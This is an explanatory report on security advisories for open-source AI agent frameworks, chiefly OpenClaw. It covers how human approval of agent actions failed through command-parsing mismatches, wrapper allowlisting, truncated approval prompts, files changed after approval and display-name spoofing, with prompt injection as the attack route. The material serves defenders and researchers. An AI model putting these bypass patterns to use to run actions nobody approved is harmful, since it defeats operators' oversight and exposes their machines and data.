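# What security advisories for open-source AI agent frameworks reveal about failures of human approval

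## Agents, approval prompts and security advisories

An agent framework is software that connects a language model to tools, such as a command shell, a file system, a web browser or a messaging service, and carries out the actions specified in the model's output. Developers use these frameworks to build programs that edit code, sort email or complete tasks online without a person typing each step. Many are open source, so anyone can read and run the code and look for flaws.

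A program that can run any command can also delete the wrong folder or send private files to a stranger. This can happen because the model makes a mistake, or because an attacker uses prompt injection, hiding instructions in an email or web page that the model reads. Developers therefore build in ways to keep a person in charge. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 could pause to request a person's approval, 16 let users limit what the agent could reach, and 14 let users write policies for it.

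These controls are software, and they have bugs. When maintainers learn of one, they may publish a security advisory, a public notice that names a vulnerability, the affected versions and usually the fixed version. Together, the advisories form a record of how human approval fails in practice.

### From a tool call to an action

A language model only produces output, so it relies on a surrounding program to carry out operations. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes this arrangement as a contract in which the developer specifies the available operations and their inputs, and the model chooses when to request one. The request, called a tool call, is a structured message containing a tool's name and arguments. The program performs the operation and adds the result to the conversation. The model then continues, perhaps with another tool call, until it produces a final answer.

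OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, a guide to the company's toolkit for building agents, gives an example in which a user asks for the weather in Oakland and San Francisco. The developer has supplied a weather tool that takes a place name. Any lookup for San Francisco needs approval, a rule included only to demonstrate the feature. The model outputs one tool call for each city.

The Oakland call does not match the rule, so it runs at once. The San Francisco call does, so the toolkit records a pending approval and pauses the run, and the program prints a question that includes the agent's name, the tool's name and the arguments. If the user types "yes", the program marks the call as approved and resumes the run. The lookup executes only then, and it returns a sentence saying the weather is sunny, which the model uses in its reply. If the user types "no", the lookup never runs and the model receives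 a rejection message instead of the result.

The model enforces none of this. It can request a San Francisco lookup whatever the rule is, and only the code around it prevents the lookup. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that in agents people install on their own computers, every component, from the one that parses the model's output to the one that checks permissions, runs with the full privileges of the user who launched the program. No internal barrier contains a fault in any of them. A permission check that runs after the action it should have prevented is an ordinary programming error, but here the action may be a command on the user's own machine.

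### The six steps of an approval

The weather lookup went through six steps. An error at any of them can let an action run that nobody agreed to.

1. The framework builds the request. It turns the model's output into a specific tool and specific arguments, here the weather tool and "San Francisco". Everything afterwards depends on this being the same request that the framework checks, displays and executes. Even the name of a tool can be ambiguous. Under the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools, two servers may each offer a tool called "search", and a program that combines them needs some way to tell the two apart.

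2. Policy determines whether to ask. A rule may cover every use of a tool or, as with San Francisco, only some arguments. Frameworks often keep an allowlist as well, a stored list of commands, tools or senders that they accept without asking again. Strands Agents, another agent framework, runs its checks in sequence: a call that is allowed or already trusted executes immediately, and only the remainder goes to a person. When this step goes wrong, the usual symptom is that no prompt appears.

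3. The framework shows the action to a person. What people see varies a great deal. Wang and colleagues found prompts that gave no context at all, prompts that printed the raw command, and previews that displayed every change to a file. Prompts for single commands, the most common kind, tended to be the least informative. The Model Context Protocol recommends that programs display a tool's inputs before calling it, but mandates no particular interface.

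4. An authorised person answers. A program running in a terminal can usually assume that whoever is at the keyboard may decide. A framework that sends its prompts to a group chat has to check who replied. It also has to interpret the reply correctly. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, the documentation for a widely used open-source framework, lists four possible responses: approve the call, edit it, reject it, or respond in the tool's place. LangChain warns developers not to use the last of these for a refusal, because the model receives the person's message as a successful result.

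5. The framework stores the answer and fixes its scope. A "yes" might cover one call, every call to the same tool until the run ends, or all matching calls from then on. OpenAI's toolkit offers the middle option and saves the choice with the paused run, so that it still applies after a restart. The framework must also attach each answer to the right call. In LangChain's default mode, a reviewer receives several pending calls as one batch, and the program must return the decisions in the same order.

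6. The action runs within its limits. The framework should execute the approved call, with the approved arguments, as many times as the person agreed to. Even "once" takes some care. LangChain describes a case in its newer mode, which handles each call separately. If a program submits several answers together and one is invalid, the other tools can run while their approvals still appear to be pending, and answering those approvals again runs the tools twice.

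An error at one step can cancel a correct decision at another. When a paused LangChain run resumes, the framework evaluates the developer's rule from step 2 a second time. LangChain warns that if the rule no longer requires approval, the tool runs and the framework ignores the reviewer's answer, even a rejection. In its documentation, LangChain advises developers to write rules that always give the same result for the same call. A rule that must hold on every path through the code is called an invariant, and "no denied action runs" is probably the most basic invariant of an approval system.

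The "person" in step 4 is now sometimes a model. Wang and colleagues wrote that no deployed system relied on a language model alone to judge whether an action was safe, but this was already becoming outdated when they wrote it. In April 2026 OpenAI added an optional feature to Codex, its coding agent, that replaces the user's approval with review by a separate agent, according to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). The other five steps remain necessary, since a reviewing model can also receive a misleading description or have its answer applied to the wrong call. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* states that an action does not run if the review breaks down or times out. Engineers call this failing closed, meaning that the software refuses an action when it cannot determine whether the action is permitted.

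### Approval gates, tool gating and sandboxes

The approval gate is the code that handles steps 2 to 5 and enforces the answer at step 6. It decides whether an action needs consent, asks for it and applies the result. Frameworks often use two other controls alongside it. Tool gating is a set of rules that limit which tools, arguments or callers the framework permits, with or without an approval prompt. A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits what an action can reach, regardless of who approved it.

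People easily mistake one control for another. OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that people often operate through messaging apps. *Sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated*, part of its documentation, distinguishes where a tool runs from which tools are available. The tool policy works by name, so if an operator blocks the tools for writing and editing files but leaves the shell available, the agent can still change files through shell commands. To make the agent read-only, the operator would also need to remove the shell or restrict file access through the sandbox.

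Used well, each control reduces the need for the others. An agent with no shell never produces a prompt about a shell command. A sandbox lets the framework ask only about actions that cross its boundary. In its standard configuration, OpenAI's Codex edits files and runs commands inside the working folder without asking, but requests approval to edit files elsewhere or use the network. According to Wang and colleagues, Anthropic reported that a similar design cut prompts in its coding agent, Claude Code, by 84%. Approval gates, in turn, let the operator keep the sandbox tight and the list of tools short, because a person can grant a single exception when the need arises.

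But a framework that relies on a sandbox instead of an approval prompt has no protection left if the sandbox is missing or too permissive. Operators can weaken a sandbox without noticing. For example, any folder they share with an OpenClaw container is visible inside it, and writable unless they specify otherwise. OpenClaw offers some users a stricter setting that blocks execution if the required sandbox cannot be created.

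The controls also differ in what it takes to defeat them. Wang and colleagues note that a bug in the application or a successful prompt injection can bypass a check in the application's own code. Escaping a sandbox enforced by the operating system requires a flaw in the operating system. Most approval gates are the weaker kind, because the agent framework has to implement them itself. However, a sandbox has no information about what the user wanted, so it allows disastrous edits to files in the working folder as well as useful ones.

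### How an advisory comes about

Most of the process is private. Someone finds a flaw and reports it to the maintainers, ideally through a confidential channel. GitHub, the main hosting site for open-source code, provides one that projects can switch on (GitHub, *How-tos for fixing vulnerabilities*). The maintainers open a draft advisory, discuss the problem there and can prepare the fix in a temporary private copy of the code (GitHub, *Creating a repository security advisory*). They then release a fixed version and publish the advisory.

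Projects do not always follow that ideal order, and the delays between report, fix and advisory determine how long users remain exposed. GitHub's *Publishing a repository security advisory* requires the draft to include affected versions, but only urges maintainers to add a fixed version before publication. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) collected 295 advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that mentioned language-model components. Of the 162 that concerned packages in PyPI, the main registry for Python software, 30 had no fix at the time of collection.

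Maintainers can also request a CVE number, the international identifier for a vulnerability. According to GitHub's *Repository security advisories*, GitHub can assign the number unless another numbering authority covers the project, and it sends the record to the central CVE database once the advisory is public. GitHub also runs an Advisory Database, whose reviewers check that each entry is valid, has a full description and identifies the package. For reviewed entries, GitHub automatically alerts developers who depend on the package and have turned alerts on. It sends no alerts for unreviewed entries, which it imports automatically from the US government's National Vulnerability Database. A flaw can therefore be public on a project's page without many of the software's users knowing about it.

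A single flaw may carry several labels, each with a different job.

| Label or database | What it records | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| GHSA | GitHub's identifier for an advisory. The entry lists the package, affected versions, severity and type of weakness | No field shows whether a language model was involved |
| CVE | An international number that lets different databases refer to the same vulnerability | Some advisories have none |
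| CWE | The type of programming weakness, such as incorrect authorization (CWE-863) | Describes the error in the code, not how a model's output reached it |
| CVSS | A severity score from 0 to 10, based on how an attacker reaches the flaw, what access the attack needs and what harm it can do | The basic score does not measure how often attackers use the flaw |
| OSV | An open database and file format that combines advisories from many sources and lists affected versions in a form software can read | Only as complete as the sources it draws on |

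The CWE labels give a first indication of what goes wrong. In the broad sample that Shifat and colleagues studied, familiar coding errors dominated. The most frequent label, with 24 occurrences, was code injection, in which a program executes text that it should have treated as data. The pattern differs for OpenClaw alone, where *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) placed 184 of 521 CWE labels for reported weaknesses, about 35%, under access control. The two studies grouped their labels differently, so the comparison is loose, but one would expect many access-control weaknesses in software whose main job is to decide which actions may proceed on someone's behalf.

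### What the record can and cannot show

Advisories are most useful as evidence of how failures happen. A good one identifies which rule failed and under what conditions, and the corresponding code change shows how the maintainers repaired it. The mistakes also recur, so old cases are informative about new ones. Zhang and colleagues wrote automated code-checking rules based on 229 earlier OpenClaw advisories, then tested them on 217 later ones. With one analysis tool, the rules detected 66.8% of the later flaws, against 21.7% for that tool's standard rules. With a second tool, the figures were 75.1% and 13.8%. The rules could not have done so well if each flaw were a one-off. They are still far from finished, because on live code they also raised many warnings that people had to check by hand.

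Advisory counts are much less informative. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) used 470 advisories, while Zhang and colleagues used 446 that they could trace to the source code. *ASTELD* (2026) reports that public trackers listed more than 100 advisories, but only a little over ten CVEs, within five months of the project's sudden rise in popularity. Security vendors published larger totals under other counting rules. Entry dates can also mislead, because they record when somebody logged a flaw and show very little about when developers introduced it. *ASTELD* notes that trackers added nine entries in four days in March 2026.

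A large number of advisories can reflect more scrutiny rather than worse code. Popular projects attract researchers, and the list grows quickly if maintainers publish a separate advisory for every fix. A project may have no advisories because nobody has examined it, or because its maintainers fix vulnerabilities in ordinary updates without announcing them. A fair comparison between two frameworks would require the same people to audit both with the same effort, and advisory totals aren't produced that way.

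The record also doesn't include flaws that nobody has found yet. Shifat and colleagues cite earlier research which found that vulnerabilities in Python packages often took more than three years to surface. Most agent frameworks are younger than that. AI tools may well be shortening the delay, but the current advisories are probably not close to a full list.

Advisories also rarely establish how often attackers used a flaw. *ASTELD* cites estimates that more than 15,000 OpenClaw installations were vulnerable to known remote code execution attacks, but the number of actual break-ins could be much lower.

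Security advisories can document approval failures caused by the software, such as a prompt that never appeared, displayed the wrong command or accepted an answer from the wrong person. When a user clicks "yes" without reading, the software has worked as its developers intended, so there is no vulnerability to report. Evidence of that failure has to come from user studies.

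## OpenClaw's command approvals

OpenClaw launched in November 2025 as Clawdbot, became Moltbot in January 2026 after a trademark dispute, and took its present name on 29 January. According to *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, it passed 200,000 GitHub stars within weeks of the second renaming. The project did not yet have a mature process for handling vulnerability reports. OpenClaw can run commands on its owner's computer, and it keeps a person in charge mainly by asking first. That made it an obvious target for security researchers, and it now has the longest advisory record of any agent framework.

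### The advisory record

*A Security Analysis* counted 470 OpenClaw advisories between 31 January and 15 April 2026, in three waves. A coordinated audit produced 73 by 16 February. Another 150 followed in the last twelve days of that month, while maintainers were still merging fixes from the audit, and 247 more arrived by mid-April. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) has the latest count, with 629 OpenClaw advisories in GitHub data downloaded on 23 September, more than for any other project. TensorFlow, a much older machine-learning library, came second with 421. The September count covers only advisories that GitHub had reviewed, so it is not directly comparable with the April count.

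The maintainers reject more reports than they publish. In a blog post, OpenClaw's founder wrote that the project had received 1,309 reports between 10 January and 30 April. Maintainers had published 535 of them and closed 746 as invalid. They had closed 95 of the 109 reports labelled critical. Some of the rejected reports described only the agent's intended ability to run commands. Others depended on a disagreement about what the software is for. OpenClaw's design assumes one trusted person per agent, so if someone shares an agent with people they distrust and those people use its tools, the maintainers do not count that as a vulnerability.

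*A Security Analysis* sorted the 470 advisories by the component at fault.

| Component | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway, the central server that authenticates connections and routes requests | 121 | 25.7% |
| Messaging channels, such as Telegram and Slack | 119 | 25.3% |
| Command-policy engine, which decides whether a command needs approval | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tool dispatch, which turns the model's requests into operations | 69 | 14.7% |
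| Containers | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills (add-on instructions and code) | 28 | 6.0% |
| Text supplied to the model | 11 | 2.3% |
| Other | 6 | 1.3% |

In February, the command-policy engine had the most advisories, with 46 of the first 190. The gateway and the messaging channels have since overtaken it, although its count kept rising.

Approval failures also occur outside those 77 advisories. In one gateway flaw, any caller the gateway accepted as an operator could use the same route to run a command and to rewrite the list of commands that needed no approval. An attacker with a stolen access token could therefore approve a program in advance, and the agent would later run it without a prompt. The maintainers removed the editing functions from that route. *A Security Analysis* recommends a separate, more trusted protocol for changing approval rules remotely.

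### How allowlist mode reaches a decision

*Exec approvals*, the documentation that shipped with OpenClaw in June 2026, lists five modes that operators can choose from. "Deny" blocks all commands on the host computer, and "full" runs them all without a prompt. The other three modes use an allowlist. If a command isn't on it, OpenClaw refuses the command, asks a person, or sends it to an automatic reviewer before involving a person, depending on the mode.

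Most of the advisories below concern an allowlist combined with a setting called "ask on miss", which asks for approval only when no stored approval matches the command. With this setup, a command goes through four stages.

1. OpenClaw analyses the text of the command to work out which program it would start. If the text chains several commands together, each one has to pass.

2. OpenClaw compares the result with the approvals stored for that agent. An entry identifies a program by name or by its location on the disk, and can also restrict the arguments. A separate list covers simple utilities that OpenClaw accepts as long as the command uses no forbidden options.

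3. If everything matches, the command runs without a prompt. Otherwise OpenClaw asks the operator. If it can't reach anyone to ask, it refuses by default.

4. The operator can allow the command once, deny it, or choose "allow always". The last option adds an entry to the stored approvals, so a similar command will match at stage 2 next time.

An error in either of the first two stages means the operator never gets a chance to object. OpenClaw also has a stricter setting, "always", which prompts for every command and ignores earlier "allow always" answers.

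### Why the text of a command is a poor guide

OpenClaw's command approvals depend on software being able to determine what a command will do from its text. This usually works for simple commands. But before a shell starts a program, it applies its own rules to the text, and these can join pieces together, split them or run one command inside another. The program then interprets its arguments by its own rules. Some programs, known as wrappers, exist mainly to launch other programs.

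The approval checker therefore has to predict how other software will interpret the same text. If it predicts wrongly, the computer performs a different action from the one the checker approved.

*A Security Analysis* traces three flaws that the maintainers fixed between 22 and 24 February to this premise. In the first, the shell joined text that the checker had treated differently, so the checker missed a command hidden inside another. In the second, the checker looked for forbidden options by their exact spelling, but the program also accepted other spellings. The third involved a program that can act as many tools, including a shell, but that the checker treated as a single ordinary program. The maintainers fixed these as separate bugs, in separate code changes.

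OSV's *GHSA-796m-2973-wc5q* (2026) describes a related flaw from February. The checker worked out which program a wrapper would start and approved the command on that basis. OpenClaw then ran the original text, which the wrapper could interpret differently. An attacker needed some influence over the command, for example through prompt injection, but did not have to break into the computer first.

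Two people reported versions of this flaw, and the maintainers published two advisories. Both cite the same main code change, so one mistake appears twice in the record.

### Approving program A and permitting action B

When an operator misunderstands a request, answering "allow always" can extend the mistake to later requests. Suppose program A is a wrapper that starts whichever program is named in its arguments. The agent asks to use A to start a harmless program that lists the files in a folder. The operator expects to see this request often and chooses "allow always".

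OpenClaw now has to decide what to store. If it stores "A is allowed", it records permission for anything that A can launch, although the operator agreed only to a file listing. The next day the agent, perhaps influenced by a malicious email, asks to use A to delete the folder. The checker finds A on the list and runs the command without a prompt.

OpenClaw had this flaw until version 2026.2.22. According to OSV's *GHSA-6j27-pc5c-m8w8* (2026), for a set of known wrappers, the repaired version stores the program inside the wrapper. In the example, the entry would cover the file-listing program, so a request for B would not match and would trigger a prompt. If OpenClaw can't safely determine the inner program, it fails closed.

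The repair depended on recognising wrappers, and it initially recognised only five. These did not include the program that can act as many tools, which required a new module. In late March, more than a month after learning of the general problem, the maintainers fixed another case in which "allow always" stored the launching program instead of its target. OSV's *CVE-2026-41380* (2026) places this fix in version 2026.3.28.

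In May, OpenClaw had the reverse of its February problem, in which the stored rule covered the outer program but missed the inner one. Corgea's *OpenClaw* entry for CVE-2026-53848 describes a checker that evaluated the inner command while OpenClaw still executed the wrapper around it. An acceptable inner command could therefore get the wrapper approved, even though a wrapper can have effects of its own and a correct check has to account for both programs. Version 2026.5.26 fixed the flaw.

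Another May update, version 2026.5.12, fixed a safeguard that checks a command again just before it runs. OSV's *CVE-2026-53806* (2026) reports that this second check incorrectly parsed some combinations of shell options and could let unapproved content through. A second check helps less if it relies on the same kind of text analysis as the first.

The maintainers may have made progress between February and May, since the later flaws involved narrower circumstances and researchers were looking harder. But the same part of the software repeatedly failed to limit an approval to what the operator had agreed to.

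### Who was exposed

Many of these flaws affected only operators who had opted into allowlist mode. According to OSV's *GHSA-3c6h-g97w-fg78* (2026), the flaw involving alternative spellings of options affected only those who had also set OpenClaw to ask for approval only when a command didn't match the allowlist, and had added one particular utility to the list of safe programs.

Operators in "full" mode with prompts switched off weren't exposed either, but only because they had no approval step to bypass. The people affected had tried to limit their agents. They may also have accepted more risk elsewhere, such as by letting an agent read untrusted email, because they expected the allowlist to catch dangerous commands.

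The maintainers advised users affected by the "allow always" flaw to have OpenClaw ask every time, or block commands altogether, until they could upgrade. Asking every time protects against this kind of flaw, but it creates many more prompts and doesn't help if the prompt itself is wrong.

In OSV's *GHSA-48wf-g7cp-gr3m* (2026), the second advisory on the wrapper mismatch, the maintainers say they rated the flaw medium because approvals are "operator safety controls". Anyone who can log in to the gateway is already a trusted operator, so the flaw didn't give outsiders access. Yet the advisory on option spellings, published the same day for a flaw fixed in the same version, gives a high rating of 8.8 out of 10, against 5.3 for the wrapper mismatch, even though both flaws let a command skip approval in allowlist mode. The difference may be due more to the scoring than to the likely harm.

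The maintainers' distinction is reasonable, since a flaw that lets strangers into the system is usually worse than one that weakens a safeguard for its owner. It is less convincing when the threat is prompt injection, because the dangerous command comes from the agent, and an owner can lose files even if nobody else has access. Approval prompts exist largely to stop such commands.

### What the approver saw

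Suppose OpenClaw correctly decides to ask. The operator's answer is then only as good as the description on the screen.

The clearest failure is an approval screen that shortened long commands. According to GitLab's *GHSA-xww8-gqvh-92x9* (2026), OpenClaw could show only the beginning of a command but execute all of it. Someone could read a harmless opening and approve the command without seeing the rest. GitLab's advisory database listed the flaw on 2 July 2026 with a severity of 8 out of 10. A CVE record had been public since 12 June, as OSV's *CVE-2026-53829* (2026) shows, and the fix was in version 2026.5.18.

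The flaw affected installations that had approvals turned on. Miggo's *GHSA-xww8-gqvh-92x9* page adds that an authenticated caller had to be able to create a request long enough for the display to cut it off. Outsiders could not use the flaw to gain access, but it undermined approval more directly than a missing prompt does, because it could record a person as agreeing to something they had never seen.

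OpenClaw had already fixed a similar problem elsewhere in its software. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-26320* entry describes a confirmation window in the Mac application, then in beta, that appeared when a link tried to send the agent a message. The window showed only the first 240 characters, but clicking "Run" sent the whole message. Version 2026.2.14 corrected this. The later flaw, in the prompt for approving commands, was fixed about three months after that. A project-wide rule that users can approve only text shown on screen would have covered both flaws.

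Prompts could also mislead by showing text that differed from the command OpenClaw would run. GitLab's *GHSA-hwpq-rrpf-pgcq* (2026), an advisory from early March, concerned a display that tidied up the command text. OpenClaw used the tidied version to identify the approval but ran the original, and the two could refer to different programs. OSV's *CVE-2026-32971* (2026) records that the prompt showed text extracted from inside a command instead of the command that would run. The extraction probably made the prompt easier to read, but it also hid the outer program, which could be the harmful part.

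OSV's *GHSA-4hmj-39m8-jwc7* (2026) describes a flaw that let control characters into an approval prompt. A terminal interprets these characters as instructions for drawing the screen, so untrusted text could alter the prompt around it. An approval screen has to show untrusted text as plain characters.

These cases show a conflict in the design of approval prompts. People find a short summary easier to judge than a long command, but any summary leaves something out. If the prompt shows the exact text instead, few people will carefully read several hundred characters of shell code. A framework could display a summary beside the full command, or reject commands too long to review. Either would be safer than silently cutting the text, though neither makes a complicated command easy to understand.

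### Commands that changed after approval

Even an accurate prompt can become outdated, because the operator may take minutes to answer and files can change in the meantime. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, meaning that something changes after the software checks it but before the software uses it.

OpenClaw was open to this problem because its gateway collects the approval, but a separate process, often on another device, may run the command. In February the gateway compared the name of the folder in which the command would run only as text, and the other process looked up the actual folder later. GCVE's *GHSA-MWCG-WFQ3-4GJC* (2026) explains that somebody could redirect the name to a different folder between those two steps. The command would then have run in a folder the operator had not approved, although the text of the request was unchanged.

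Version 2026.2.25 blocked redirection of the folder itself but not of folders further up the path, so the next release, 2026.2.26, had to fix that. GCVE's *GHSA-F7WW-2725-QVW2* (2026) records a more extensive second repair, in which OpenClaw began preparing a fixed plan with the exact arguments, folder, agent and session before it asked for approval. It stored the plan with the approval request and used the stored values when it forwarded the command.

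A fixed plan still leaves out the contents of the files it refers to. If an operator approves running a script, the command consists of little more than the script's name. Someone who can edit the file after the approval can replace everything the script does. The repair for this took several attempts:

- On 7 March 2026 the maintainers tied approvals to the contents of shell scripts and of scripts for a few other languages.
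- On 8 March they reviewed the change and found two more script-running programs that it did not cover.
- On 9 March they added those two, in what GitLab's *GHSA-8g75-q649-6pv6* (2026) calls a "complete fix".
- On 13 March they published another advisory, because still other script runners had the same weakness.

OSV's *GHSA-qc36-x95h-7j53* (2026) attributes this to OpenClaw's built-in list of script runners. When a program was not on the list, OpenClaw recorded no file contents and skipped the final comparison. The 9 March repair was an incomplete fix because it stopped the reported cases but left the same rule breakable elsewhere. Since version 2026.3.11, OpenClaw has refused to run commands of this kind on the basis of an approval unless it can identify exactly one local file and record its contents.

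Almost three months after OpenClaw introduced stored plans, at least one path could still run something other than what the operator had approved. According to GitLab's *GHSA-2j8v-hwgc-x698* (2026), OpenClaw approved one set of arguments and then rebuilt a different set for execution. The flaw affected commands that used a shell as a wrapper, and version 2026.5.18 fixed it. VulnCheck's *CVE-2026-53822* (2026) record appeared on 12 June, the same day as the one for shortened displays.

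*ASTELD* also reports that the approval code and the execution code differed in how they processed environment variables, the settings a program receives when it starts. As a result, a request could change these settings without triggering a prompt. A command's text may therefore be the same at approval and execution even though the command runs under different conditions.

### How far the repairs go

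The maintainers' main repairs were to make OpenClaw reject commands it could not interpret, better identify the program that would actually run, and tie each approval to a more exact description of the action.

Refusing unclear commands is probably the most valuable of these, because it doesn't require the maintainers to foresee every trick. The February fix for option spellings, for example, rejects any unknown or ambiguous option. However, this approach works only when the checker detects that a command is unclear, and it may interpret a command incorrectly without any sign of a problem.

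Refusals also have drawbacks. OpenClaw's founder acknowledged that the project had tightened allowlists and accepted some loss of features for ordinary users, mostly to counter threats in shared installations. If OpenClaw blocks or questions too many legitimate commands, some operators will switch to "full" mode, and the stricter check will no longer protect anyone on those machines.

Finding the real program in every case is harder. *A Security Analysis* argues that a longer list of forbidden text will not solve the problem and that the allowlist must account for how the shell will interpret a command. This approach would have stopped the February flaws. But shells and utilities differ between computers and change over time, so a checker that imitates them will sometimes be wrong. The history of wrappers between February and May suggests that the gaps are hard to close one at a time.

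A more reliable approach is to run the result of the analysis instead of the original text. The February fix for the wrapper mismatch did this for some commands. OpenClaw checked a planned set of arguments, rebuilt the command from that plan and ran the rebuilt version. If the analysis is wrong, the command may fail, which is much better than running an unapproved one. The approach works only if the plan stays unchanged until execution, and the argument-rebuilding flaw fixed in May violated that condition.

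By June, OpenClaw's documentation stated that approval for a command sent to another device covers the exact arguments, the folder, any environment settings and, where possible, the location of the program. It also stated that the gateway rejects the request if the caller changes the command, folder, agent or session after requesting approval.

The same documentation describes the protection for script files as "best-effort". OpenClaw can record the contents of one script, but that script may load other files, and OpenClaw does not model every way a programming language can do so. Some programs also accept code directly in their arguments, leaving no file to record. An optional setting requires fresh approval for such commands even if the program is on the allowlist.

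Stored approvals can also be broader than an operator realises. An allowlist entry that names a program without restricting its arguments covers every use of that program. Adding a narrower entry does not restrict the program while the broad one remains, because a command that doesn't match the narrow entry can still match the broad one. Another optional setting automatically trusts programs that installed skills refer to, and OpenClaw advises operators who want strict control to leave it off.

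*ASTELD* noted in August 2026 that nobody had written a formal specification of correct approval for any agent system. A useful one would require the software to check, display and run the same action. "The same" is hard to define because two identical commands can do different things if a script has changed in between, while a definition that included every file a program might read would constantly invalidate approvals. OpenClaw currently compromises by comparing the command, the context in which it runs and at most one file.

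## One mistake repeated across OpenClaw's messaging channels and platforms

OpenClaw takes instructions through messaging apps, but only from permitted people. Each app has its own adapter, a piece of code that receives messages, checks the sender against a list of those people and passes accepted messages to the gateway. Developers wrote this check separately for each app, which made the adapters sibling paths, meaning separate pieces of code that should enforce the same rule. Many of the adapters contained the same mistake in this check.

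*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* examined the 35 channel advisories in its February snapshot, which spanned 15 platforms. In 13, the adapter recognised permitted senders by a name or handle that users can change. In another 10, the adapter failed to verify that a message came from the platform. The remaining 12 involved leaked credentials or untrusted content reaching the agent. This breakdown doesn't cover the many channel advisories added by April.

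### Names instead of account numbers

A messaging platform usually gives each account a permanent identifier, often a long number, and lets the user choose a display name. Only the identifier is safe to use for access control.

Nextcloud Talk, a chat app that organisations can run on their own servers, sends a permanent identifier and a display name with every message. OpenClaw's adapter checked the identifier against the operator's list, but it also accepted a match on the display name. An unlisted user could get in by changing their display name to a listed identifier. OSV's *Nextcloud Talk allowlist bypass via actor.name display name spoofing* (2026) notes that this affected only people with the optional Nextcloud plugin installed, and that the maintainers fixed the plugin in version 2026.2.6.

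Telegram usernames are optional, and someone else can claim one after its owner gives it up. If an operator had listed a friend's username, the new holder could then have gained access without any change to the operator's settings.

The details varied between apps:

- For Feishu, a workplace messaging app, OpenClaw's documentation told operators to list permanent identifiers. According to GCVE's *OpenClaw has a Feishu allowFrom authorization bypass via display-name collision* (2026), the code compared display names as well, so even operators who followed the instructions were exposed.
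- Matrix accounts belong to particular servers, and people on different servers can have the same short name. OSV's *CVE-2026-28471* (2026) describes an adapter that accepted display names and also short names without the server.
- On Discord, OpenClaw simplified names before comparing them. Two different names could become identical, as Vulners' *OpenClaw has a Discord `allowFrom` slug-collision authorization bypass* explains.
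- For Google Chat, the adapter accepted email addresses alongside permanent identifiers. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-22436* reproduces the maintainers' reason, which was ease of use.

An accepted sender can ask for anything the agent's tools allow. Commands on the allowlist need no approval, and if a prompt appears for another command, the operator may well approve it because the request seems to come from a colleague. The damage depends on the setup, since an intruder can do very little with an agent that can only look up the weather.

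The severity ratings range widely. The Nextcloud flaw received 9.3 out of 10, while OSV's *OpenClaw Telegram allowlist authorization accepted mutable usernames* (2026) lists a score of 6.9. The maintainers rated the Google Chat flaw low because Google authenticates the messages and an attacker would generally need administrative control over an organisation's accounts. The lower rating is fair, since taking over a company's email administration is much harder than changing a display name.

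### Tests that confirmed the mistake

OpenClaw's automated tests for this code passed. One Telegram test checked that the adapter accepted a group message from someone whose username was on the list. That gave the developers evidence that the feature worked, but they had no test of whether it was safe.

According to *A Security Analysis*, the fix kept that test but reversed the expected result, so the adapter now has to block the message. Support for name matching was deliberate in the Nextcloud code too, which recorded whether a sender had matched by identifier or by name. A test in which a stranger adopted a permitted person's name would have exposed the problem, but the developers would first have had to consider that an attacker could control names.

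The repairs mostly removed code. Each message already contained the permanent identifier, so the maintainers could delete the comparison with the name. In the Nextcloud repair, they also removed "name" from the list of possible match types, so the type checker now reports an error if any remaining code depends on a name match. This gives some protection against the mistake returning.

Deleting the comparison would have locked out anyone an operator had listed by username. The maintainers therefore extended OpenClaw's repair tool to look up each Telegram username and replace it with the account number, and they added a warning about old entries. The advisory describes the conversion as best-effort. Operators should check the results, since a lookup finds whoever holds the username now, who may not be the person originally listed.

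### The same flaw in May

The maintainers tried to fix the problem across the project. On 24 February 2026 they merged OpenClaw's *fix(security): make allowFrom id-only by default with dangerous name opt-in*, which made sender lists match only permanent identifiers by default. Operators who still wanted to match names had to turn on a setting with "dangerously" in its name. The change also updated OpenClaw's *Security Policy*.

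Yet in May the maintainers fixed name-matching flaws in five more adapters, for Slack, Zalo, Matrix, Discord and Microsoft Teams. Matrix and Discord had already had advisories about names. IANS's *OpenClaw Zero-Days Allow Attackers to Hijack Agents Across Messaging Platforms* (2026) called this a repeated design weakness rather than a one-off bug, which seems right. The term "zero-days" is more doubtful, because it normally refers to flaws that become known before a fix exists, and the fixed versions date from May, before the article appeared on 8 June.

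VPNCentral's *Five OpenClaw Flaws Let Attackers Hijack Trusted AI Agent Access*, a trade article based on another write-up, offers an explanation for why the flaws survived. The adapters could check permanent identifiers when a message arrived, but they built the list of permitted identifiers at startup by looking up names. If somebody had taken a listed name before a restart, the adapter would add that person's permanent identifier to the list. Every later check would then correctly compare identifiers, but against a list that included the wrong person. If this account is accurate, the February change fixed the comparison but left the lookup unsafe.

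The same article reports that researchers found all five flaws with a tool that turned earlier advisories, including the Telegram one, into search patterns. The maintainers could have run a similar search in February. Publishing an advisory gives everyone a description of the mistake, so a project has good reason to search similar code paths for it first.

The scores for this round are hard to reconcile. OSV's *CVE-2026-53849* (2026) gives the Discord flaw 8.6, and OSV's *CVE-2026-53857* (2026) gives the Zalo flaw the same score, but OSV's *CVE-2026-62224* (2026) gives the Teams flaw 2.3. The Teams score is based on an attack that needs particular conditions and does limited harm, while the other two are based on an attack that needs no such conditions and does serious harm. An organisation that patched only high-severity flaws would have left Teams exposed to much the same mistake.

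Other errors about identity spread between adapters. GitHub's *OpenClaw's MS Teams sender allowlist bypass* (2026) explains that when an operator permitted a Teams room but left the list of permitted senders empty, the adapter accepted anyone in the room, even though the operator had chosen to restrict senders. Version 2026.3.8 fixed this. OSV's *CVE-2026-33578* (2026) records a very similar mistake in the adapters for Google Chat and personal Zalo accounts, which the maintainers did not fix until version 2026.3.28.

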